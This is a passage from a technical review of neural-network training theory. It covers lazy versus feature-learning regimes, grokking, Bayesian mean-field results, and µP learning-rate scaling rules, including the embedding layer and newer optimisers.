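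Targets of this kind favour feature learning because they depend on only one direction. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs of the same advantage for targets that depend on one or a few directions, mostly with Gaussian inputs. It concludes that no unified theory of such nonlinear cases exists yet. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further, is close to linear for language models. A fixed kernel can be adequate for fine-tuning because the features it uses come from the earlier training.

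### Grokking as late feature learning

The quadratic target shows how grokking can arise from late feature learning. When the number of examples is well above d but well below d², the starting kernel can fit the training set and still predict badly, and a network that begins lazily does the same. If its features later align with β, its error on new examples falls.

Kumar and colleagues varied the delay through the output scale α. A larger α made the network lazier and lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. In the limit of very large α, the network kept its starting kernel and never generalised well. They could control the delay in the same way in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic, and also on MNIST, in one-layer transformers and in networks that learn from another network.

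Their account requires a starting kernel that suits the task poorly, a network that starts out lazy, and a training set of intermediate size. With too few examples, the network never generalises, and with very many, the training error and the error on new examples fall together.

Something must also keep changing the features after the training error becomes small. In the equation for a pre-activation, the learned term adds up the errors on the training examples, so it stops growing once they reach zero. In the quadratic example, the kernel learns linear functions d/2 times faster than quadratic ones, or 50 times faster for d = 100, so part of the error can remain and continue to change the first layer. Weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, may also keep the features changing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that ends near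 the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift toward the feature-learning one. It says weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase.

Earlier explanations attributed grokking to shrinking weights. But Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without weight decay while their weights grew, so grokking does not require shrinking weights. Large starting weights tend to make a network lazy, which could explain why other researchers had linked them to grokking. Consistent with this, *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear models of training, lists several ways to remove the delay, including smaller starting weights, a smaller output scale and larger target values. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unclear. The experiments with α show that laziness can control the delay, but they don't rule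 out a role for weight decay in networks that use it.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian network, as in Neal's work, starts from a prior over its weights and updates it with data, so it has no learning rate. Whether the network has a fixed kernel or learns features then depends on how the prior changes with width.

A sum of m independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per neuron, shows why. Suppose the network's output for some input is this sum divided by √m, and the target is 1. The output exceeds 1 with a probability of 16% at every width. Conditioning on an output of 1 shifts the mean of each term by only 1/√m, so no single neuron has learned much. If the sum is divided by m instead, the output exceeds 1 with a probability of roughly e^(−m/2), and the same conditioning shifts the mean of every term by 1.

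With the 1/m scaling, a wide network that fits the data is therefore extremely unlikely under the prior, and a fixed amount of evidence could not outweigh the prior. Bayesian theories of the mean-field limit compensate by weighting the loss in proportion to m. This weighting plays the same role as the learning rate proportional to m in gradient descent.

Finite Bayesian networks can learn features even without the extra 1/√m. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how many examples a network needs from the probability that a random draw from the prior already resembles the target. The smaller that probability, the more examples are necessary. They consider networks with two hidden layers of widths m₁ and m₂, ordinary starting variances of 1/fan-in and a cubic target that depends on one direction. Different kinds of internal change make the target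 more or less likely:

| What the hidden layers do | Examples needed, without constants | For d = m₁ = m₂ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay as the prior has them | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Some neurons in the second layer specialise in the relevant direction | √(m₂d) | 100 |
| Some neurons in the first layer specialise, and all in the second shift slightly toward the target | (m₁m₂d)^(1/3) | 100 |

The network should adopt whichever change requires the fewest examples. In the second row, only about √(m₂/d) neurons specialise, which is ten out of 10,000 for d = 100. The change in the first row requires the fewest examples only if m₂ exceeds about d⁵. For d = 100 that is ten billion neurons, so by this estimate an ordinary network is very far from its lazy limit on such a task.

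Rubin and colleagues supported the estimate with experiments in which the number of examples a network needed to start learning was proportional to its input dimension d. Their method is heuristic and gives a lower bound. They caution that this bound can become useless under mean-field scaling, where a network may fit its training data without learning the target.

### What an infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn

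Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) proved a general result for the 1/m scaling in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their networks have a fixed number of layers and take as input a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. They ask which targets a network can learn from a polynomial number of examples, meaning at most some fixed power of d, such as d³. As d grows, this becomes a vanishing fraction of the 2^d possible inputs.

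The theorem states that three properties of a family of targets are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A Bayesian network of polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it with an error that tends to zero.

At this level of precision, infinite width therefore does not change what the network can learn. The lazy limit is much weaker. Small networks can compute parities, which depend on whether the number of −1s among certain inputs is even or odd, but Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs that kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn them.

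The proof measures the difficulty of a target by its reduced entropy. If a random network of width m fits the target to a given accuracy with probability of about e^(−ms), the reduced entropy is s, the negative log-probability per neuron. To show that a target has low reduced entropy if a small network can fit it, the proof replaces each neuron of the small network with many slightly noisy copies in a wide network. The reduced entropy then depends on the number of different neurons to copy, and stays polynomial if that number does.

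Going the other way, Vaintrob and Hänni start with an infinitely wide network and find a small one that computes nearly the same function. They split each layer's feature kernel into its eigenfunctions, which they call directions. The eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of them, for example, can be as large as 0.01. In the few directions with large eigenvalues, called active, they keep the behaviour of a sample of trained neurons. In the many remaining directions, called lazy, they replace the neurons' behaviour with fresh random draws from the prior and show that the output barely changes. The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinite one at every input.

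The theorem concerns only the number of examples needed, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent or any other practical algorithm finds the Bayesian solution. It requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. The powers of d depend on the number of layers, and the constants are not practical, so the theorem gives no useful estimate for a particular deep network.

### Active and lazy directions in one network

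The split in the proof also gives a more detailed picture of the two regimes. Vaintrob and Hänni describe the scaling by an exponent γ, which is unrelated to the divisor γ in Pehlevan and Bordelon's notes. When γ is below 1, every direction is lazy and the network is a kernel method. When γ is 1, the mean-field scaling, a few active directions adapt to the data while the rest remain random, so each neuron has both an active and a lazy part. When γ is above 1, only the active directions matter at the required accuracy.

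*Mean field sequence*, a series of blog posts that Vaintrob co-writes, applies this idea to real networks. The posts argue that asking whether such a network is in the kernel or mean-field regime "doesn't make sense", because the distinction holds strictly only at infinite width. Individual mechanisms in a finite network can still resemble one or the other. The posts treat MNIST digit recognition as mostly kernel-like, since a fixed kernel already does it well, and modular addition as a mean-field mechanism.

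A Bayesian analysis of modular addition by Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel predicts the distribution of the trained neurons. With little data, the network memorises as a kernel method would. When the training set exceeds a certain fraction of all possible sums, the network switches abruptly to a solution that generalises. This is a Bayesian counterpart of grokking in which the switch depends on the amount of data instead of training time.

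## 2021 to 2026: scaling the input layer of large models

Practitioners adopted µP to make large models cheaper to tune. Tuning means choosing good hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. This takes many trial runs, which few can afford for a model with billions of weights. *Tensor Programs V* proposed tuning a narrow model and using the same hyperparameters on a wide one. This should work under µP because each layer's activations change by a similar amount at every width. *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that several open language-model projects had already adopted µP, and that multipliers in Grok's published code suggest it was used there too.

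### Tuning a narrow model to train a wide one

*Tensor Programs V* explains the idea with a sum of m random numbers multiplied by a factor c. The best c shrinks like 1/√m, so the best value for 100 numbers is ten times too large for 10,000. Writing c = α/√m and tuning α instead solves the problem, because the best α approaches a constant as m grows. µP applies the same idea to the learning rate and the other width-dependent settings of a network. Rescaling only some of them is not enough, because the rest would need larger and larger adjustments to compensate as the network widened.

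The first test used ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. In the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under µP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192. Larger tests compared transferred settings with conventional ones:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Measure | Conventional settings | Transferred settings |
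|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million weights | 4 million weights | BLEU score (higher is better) | 35.00 | 35.33 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Test loss | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | Validation loss | 2.03 | 1.98 |

The translation scores are medians over 25 repetitions of the whole search, and both methods had the same computing budget. The software library's default settings, which were presumably heavily tuned, scored slightly higher, at 35.40. When the team copied settings from small translation and BERT models without µP, training diverged.

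For GPT-3, the search used only 7% as much compute as training the large model. However, the retrained baseline mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions, and the µP model ran at higher numerical precision because it had kept diverging at the usual one. Some of the difference in loss between the two models may come from these changes.

### The first-layer rule under Adam

Yang and Hu had derived µP for plain gradient descent, and Adam needs different exponents.

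Under plain gradient descent, the first layer of a µP network needs a learning rate proportional to m because its gradients are only about 1/m. Adam moves each weight by about η per step, however small its gradient is. The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron then changes by

|Δhⱼ| ≲ η Σᵢ |xᵢ|, with i running from 1 to d.

The sum has d terms at any width, so a constant η is enough. In a middle layer the corresponding sum has m terms, which mostly reinforce each other rather than cancel, so η has to shrink like 1/m.

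The table lists the resulting rules, with d treated as a constant. The last row shows the equivalent form of the first layer with a multiplier of √m.

| Layer | Starting size of the weights | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | m | 1 |
| Middle | 1/√m | 1 | 1/m |
| Output | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |
| First, multiplied by √m | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m |

Without the multiplier, the first layer needs a learning rate m times that of a middle layer under either optimiser, which rules out the usual practice of using one learning rate for all layers. *Tensor Programs V* measured the consequence in a Transformer with the standard parameterisation. At a fixed Adam learning rate, the first few steps changed the outputs more in wider models but changed the word embeddings by the same amount at every width. Lowering the rate enough to control the outputs therefore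 leaves the embeddings of a wide model almost untrained.

The dispute over alignment also does not affect the first-layer rule. Everett and colleagues calculated the largest stable learning rates with full alignment between updates and activations and with none. In a middle layer of a standard network under Adam, the rate scales as 1/m with full alignment and 1/√m with none. In the first layer it is constant in both cases, because there is no sum over m terms for alignment to affect.

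### The embedding table as a first layer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its embedding table stores a vector of m numbers for each token. Looking up a token's vector is the same as multiplying the table by an input with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere, so the table is a first layer whose input dimension d is the vocabulary size. Because only one entry of the input is nonzero, the weights can start at size 1 instead of 1/√d, and an Adam step with learning rate η changes each entry of the looked-up vector by about η.

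The original Transformer of 2017 multiplies its embeddings by √m, where m is the model width. µP can use the same factor, as the last row of the table above shows. In both schemes, if the embedding weights start at size 1/√m, the multiplied embeddings start at order 1. Both schemes can also use the embedding table as the output matrix. µP then multiplies the shared matrix by √m at the input and by 1/√m at the output, whereas the original Transformer has only the input factor.

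µP and the original Transformer differ mainly in training. µP combines the multiplier with a separate learning rate for each type of layer, while the original Transformer uses one rate η for all its weights. At a width of 4,096, one Adam step at that rate can change a middle-layer pre-activation by about 4,096η, but without the multiplier it would change an embedding entry by only about η. Multiplying the embeddings by √m = 64 raises the change in an entry to about 64η, which reduces the gap from a factor of 4,096 to a factor of 64.

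Under plain gradient descent, the same multiplier would supply the whole factor because it would also enlarge the gradient, an effect that Adam removes. So µP, in its √m form, needs no width-dependent learning rate for the embeddings under gradient descent, but under Adam it needs a rate of 1/√m, which is √m times the rate for the middle layers.

### Constant or falling embedding rates

Researchers disagree about whether the embedding learning rate should really stay constant as a language model widens. In the form without a multiplier, µP says that it should. Blake and colleagues found that it should fall like 1/√m. (Their rule looks like the one in the last row of the table, but they use no √m multiplier, so it really does make the embeddings learn more slowly in wider models.)

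They trained Llama-type models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The best embedding learning rate changed with width under the constant rule but not under the 1/√m rule. A model of width 2,048 trained with the 1/√m rule reached the same loss as one of width 4,096 trained with the constant rule. They gave no theoretical reason for these results.

Larger experiments support a constant rate. Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion weights. With Adam, the standard parameterisation gave the best results, beating µP, when the embeddings had a constant learning rate and all other layers had a rate proportional to 1/m. They also found that every parameterisation they tried could transfer hyperparameters, provided each type of layer had a suitable learning rate. Tuning a constant factor for each layer type on small models and reusing it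 on large ones improved the results substantially.

Kalra and Barkeshli isolated the effect of the embedding rate in GPT-type models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. They list four differences between µP and a standard model whose single learning rate falls like 1/m:

- The embedding learning rate is constant.
- The output weights start smaller.
- The weights in the normalisation layers have a constant learning rate.
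- Attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, are divided by the length of the vectors they compare instead of by its square root.

The experiments covered all 16 combinations of the four changes. Raising the embedding learning rate alone removed the standard model's training instabilities and made its learning rate transfer about as well as under µP. Lowering it in the µP model brought the instabilities back. The other three changes contributed little. The size of the output weights probably matters less in practice because training usually starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually.

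These results conflict less than they seem to. Between widths of 256 and 4,096, a standard model with a single learning rate proportional to 1/m lowers its embedding rate by a factor of 16, which everyone agrees is too much. Blake and colleagues' 1/√m rule lowers it by a factor of 4, and the constant rule leaves it unchanged. Kalra and Barkeshli's 16 combinations include only the 1/m and constant rules, so they don't show that a constant rate is better than 1/√m. Blake and colleagues compared the constant and 1/√m rules directly, but on a small dataset and in models without trainable weights in their normalisation layers.

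Vocabulary size may also matter. *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025) examines its effect and sets out µP's requirement that the input weights and their updates both be of order 1. The theory behind this requirement holds the vocabulary fixed while the width goes to infinity. Real vocabularies usually have tens of thousands of tokens and are larger than the model width, so the limit may describe the embedding table poorly even when it describes the middle layers well.

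### Why standard networks learn features anyway

Most large models still use the standard parameterisation with one learning rate for all layers. In theory, as the width m grows, plain gradient descent then becomes unstable if the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/m, and lazy if it falls as 1/m or faster. In practice, these networks learn features well, and their best learning rate often falls only as 1/√m.

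Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, traced this discrepancy to the loss function. Much of the theory assumes squared error, but classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy. The network produces a number called a logit for each class or token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

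Squared error and cross-entropy respond very differently when an output overshoots. The derivative of squared error with respect to an output f is f − y, where y is the target. If a step takes f to 100 when y is 1, the derivative is 99, and the next step is even larger. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct answer, and the predicted probability itself for any other answer, so it stays between −1 and 1 however large the logits become.

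Haas and colleagues proved what follows for standard networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by plain gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to m^(−c):

| Exponent c | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Stable, no feature learning | Stable, no feature learning |
| From 1/2 up to 1 | Training diverges | Logits grow with width, but training stays stable |
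| Below 1/2 | Training diverges | Training diverges |

At c = 1/2, the amount of feature learning in the middle layers does not depend on the width. With 10,000 neurons per layer, and leaving out constants, the logits reach about 100 and the middle layers' activations change by about 1, compared with 0.01 at c = 1. The first layer's activations change by only about 1/m, or 0.0001, when c = 1/2. Large learning rates therefore restore feature learning in the middle layers of a standard network but not in the first layer. This fits Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that the embedding learning rate is the main weakness of standard language models.

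The experiments covered fully connected networks with widths up to 16,384 and GPT-type models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Under plain gradient descent with cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell approximately as 1/√m in both types of model, and the best rate usually scaled the same way. With squared error, both rates fell approximately as 1/m. Haas and colleagues also predicted that the choice of loss would matter much less under µP, where the logits do not grow with width. In eight-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, cross-entropy had a larger advantage in the standard parameterisation than under µP, as predicted.

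Haas and colleagues considered two other explanations for the gap of √m. The first was that training with a large learning rate is unstable at first but then settles into a flatter region of the loss. But in a simplified linear model with the standard parameterisation, the largest stable learning rate still fell like 1/m. The second, suggested by Everett and colleagues, was that updates and activations are less aligned than the theory assumes. Everett and colleagues had measured the alignment of the updates and the starting weights together, so Haas and colleagues measured them separately. In Transformers, alignment often declined during training, but it depended only weakly on width even after about 2,000 batches, so it could not account for the gap.

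With Adam, the results were less uniform. The best learning rate typically fell like 1/m for deep fully connected networks and roughly like 1/√m for Transformers. Removing the trainable weights from the Transformers' normalisation layers moved the scaling toward 1/m. Each of these weights multiplies a single number, so its effects do not add up over m terms. Like first-layer weights, these weights benefit from a learning rate that does not fall with width, which may raise the best single rate for the whole model.

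The same analysis identifies a possible weakness in the scheme that Everett and colleagues favoured. The scheme's output weights start √m times larger than in µP, so the logits grow with width once training changes the features. Cross-entropy keeps training stable, but on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate still fell as the networks widened, although it had transferred well in language models. They recommend µP's learning rates on width-scaling grounds, but acknowledge that the exact conditions for transfer are poorly understood.

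### When transfer works, and when it is fast

Blake and colleagues found that the original demonstrations of transfer depended on unusual training conditions. Some of the tests in *Tensor Programs V* used a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. In a standard Llama setup, the best learning rate under µP drifted with width. Blake and colleagues restored transfer by removing the trainable weights from the normalisation layers and making the strength of weight decay independent of the learning rate.

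The u-µP method, a version of µP, sets the constants that µP leaves unspecified so that weights, activations and gradients all start with variance close to 1. This makes low-precision arithmetic easier, and nine runs tuning only the learning rate came close to the best loss. At 7 billion weights, a u-µP model and a standard one performed similarly on six benchmarks, so the benefit at this scale was mainly easier tuning and easier low-precision arithmetic. The u-µP model scored 53.4 against the standard model's 52.4 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 29.0 against 29.6 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

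µP's theory says that the best learning rate converges as the width grows, but not how quickly. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast it must converge to be useful. Suppose that a network of width m, at its best learning rate, has a loss that exceeds the infinite-width loss by about m^(−α), and that its best rate differs from the infinite-width one by about m^(−β). Near its minimum the loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate, so using the narrow network's rate in a very wide one costs about m^(−2β). Transfer is fast if this cost shrinks faster than the benefit of widening, which means 2β > α.

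Ghosh and colleagues proved that this is also the condition for transfer to beat direct tuning with the same compute. For a single hyperparameter, with α = β = 1 and training compute proportional to m², their formulas imply that 100 times as much compute reduces the remaining loss gap tenfold with transfer, but only about sixfold with direct tuning. The advantage disappears at β = 1/2.

µP does not guarantee fast transfer. In one of their experiments, a two-layer ReLU network under µP learned a target that depended on a few directions of a Gaussian input. The best Adam learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and rates tuned on narrower networks were clearly worse for wider ones.

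Fast transfer is surprising because it requires wide and narrow models to have the same best learning rate even though the wide model performs better. Ghosh and colleagues propose that a few directions in each weight matrix produce most of the decrease in loss. In Llama-type models, these directions contributed nearly the same amount at every width, while the remaining directions contributed more as width increased. If the leading directions determine the best learning rate, it can stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why transfer works at widths where the model is far from its infinite-width limit.

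Kalra and Barkeshli add that a stable optimum is not enough to judge a parameterisation. They also measure how well a simple formula predicts the loss, how much an error in the transferred learning rate raises the loss as the model widens, and how low the loss is at large width. These measures can conflict. For example, weight decay made the loss more predictable, but it also made errors in the transferred rate raise the loss more when the training data grew in proportion to the number of weights.

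Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) found µP effective for scaling up networks that approximate physics calculations, but observed a clear instability when transferring the learning rate to large networks. In *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) tested whether µP makes narrow and wide networks alike by training a network to predict properties of other networks from their weights. This predictor remained accurate on µP networks up to 42 times wider than those it was trained on, but was much less accurate when the networks used the standard parameterisation.

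### First-layer rules for newer optimisers

Each new optimiser needs its own first-layer rule, because the rule depends on how the optimiser turns a gradient into an update. *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) derives rules for several optimisers from the spectral condition, under which a first-layer update should have a spectral norm proportional to √m.

Shampoo, which rescales the gradient matrix from both sides, illustrates the method. For a gradient from a single example, the rescaling cancels the gradient's size and leaves an update of spectral norm 1. The first layer's update should have a norm proportional to √m, so its learning rate is proportional to √m. A middle layer's update should have a norm of about 1, so its learning rate does not depend on m.

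| Optimiser | First-layer learning rate | Middle-layer learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | m | 1 |
| AdamW, ADOPT, Sophia | 1 | 1/m |
| Shampoo | √m | 1 |
| LAMB | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | Not defined | 1 |

ADOPT is a variant of Adam, and Sophia sets its step sizes from an estimate of the loss's curvature. Both limit the size of each weight's update much as Adam does, so Adam's scaling rule applies to them too. LAMB scales each layer's update to the size of that layer's weights. *Tensor Programs V* also gives a constant first-layer learning rate for LAMB, but it scales the rate for the middle layers by 1/√m because an update as large as the random starting weights would have too strong an effect there.

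Gupta and colleagues found in tests on small GPT-type models that the best learning rate stayed the same across widths for ADOPT, LAMB, Sophia and Shampoo. Their derivation assumes a fixed batch size, the number of examples per step. Larger models usually train with larger batches, which requires adjusting the learning rate further.

Muon makes a weight matrix's update about equally strong in every direction. Its designers intended it only for hidden layers, so the embedding table needs another optimiser. If that is Adam, it is again unclear whether the embedding's learning rate should stay constant or fall as width grows. Muon's hyperparameters may also transfer differently across widths in the layers it does train. Ghosh and colleagues found that its progress was spread over many more directions than Adam's and depended less on the few that stay the same across widths. However, Pethick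 and colleagues show that the best learning rate for Scion, a related optimiser, stays constant across widths in GPT-type models.
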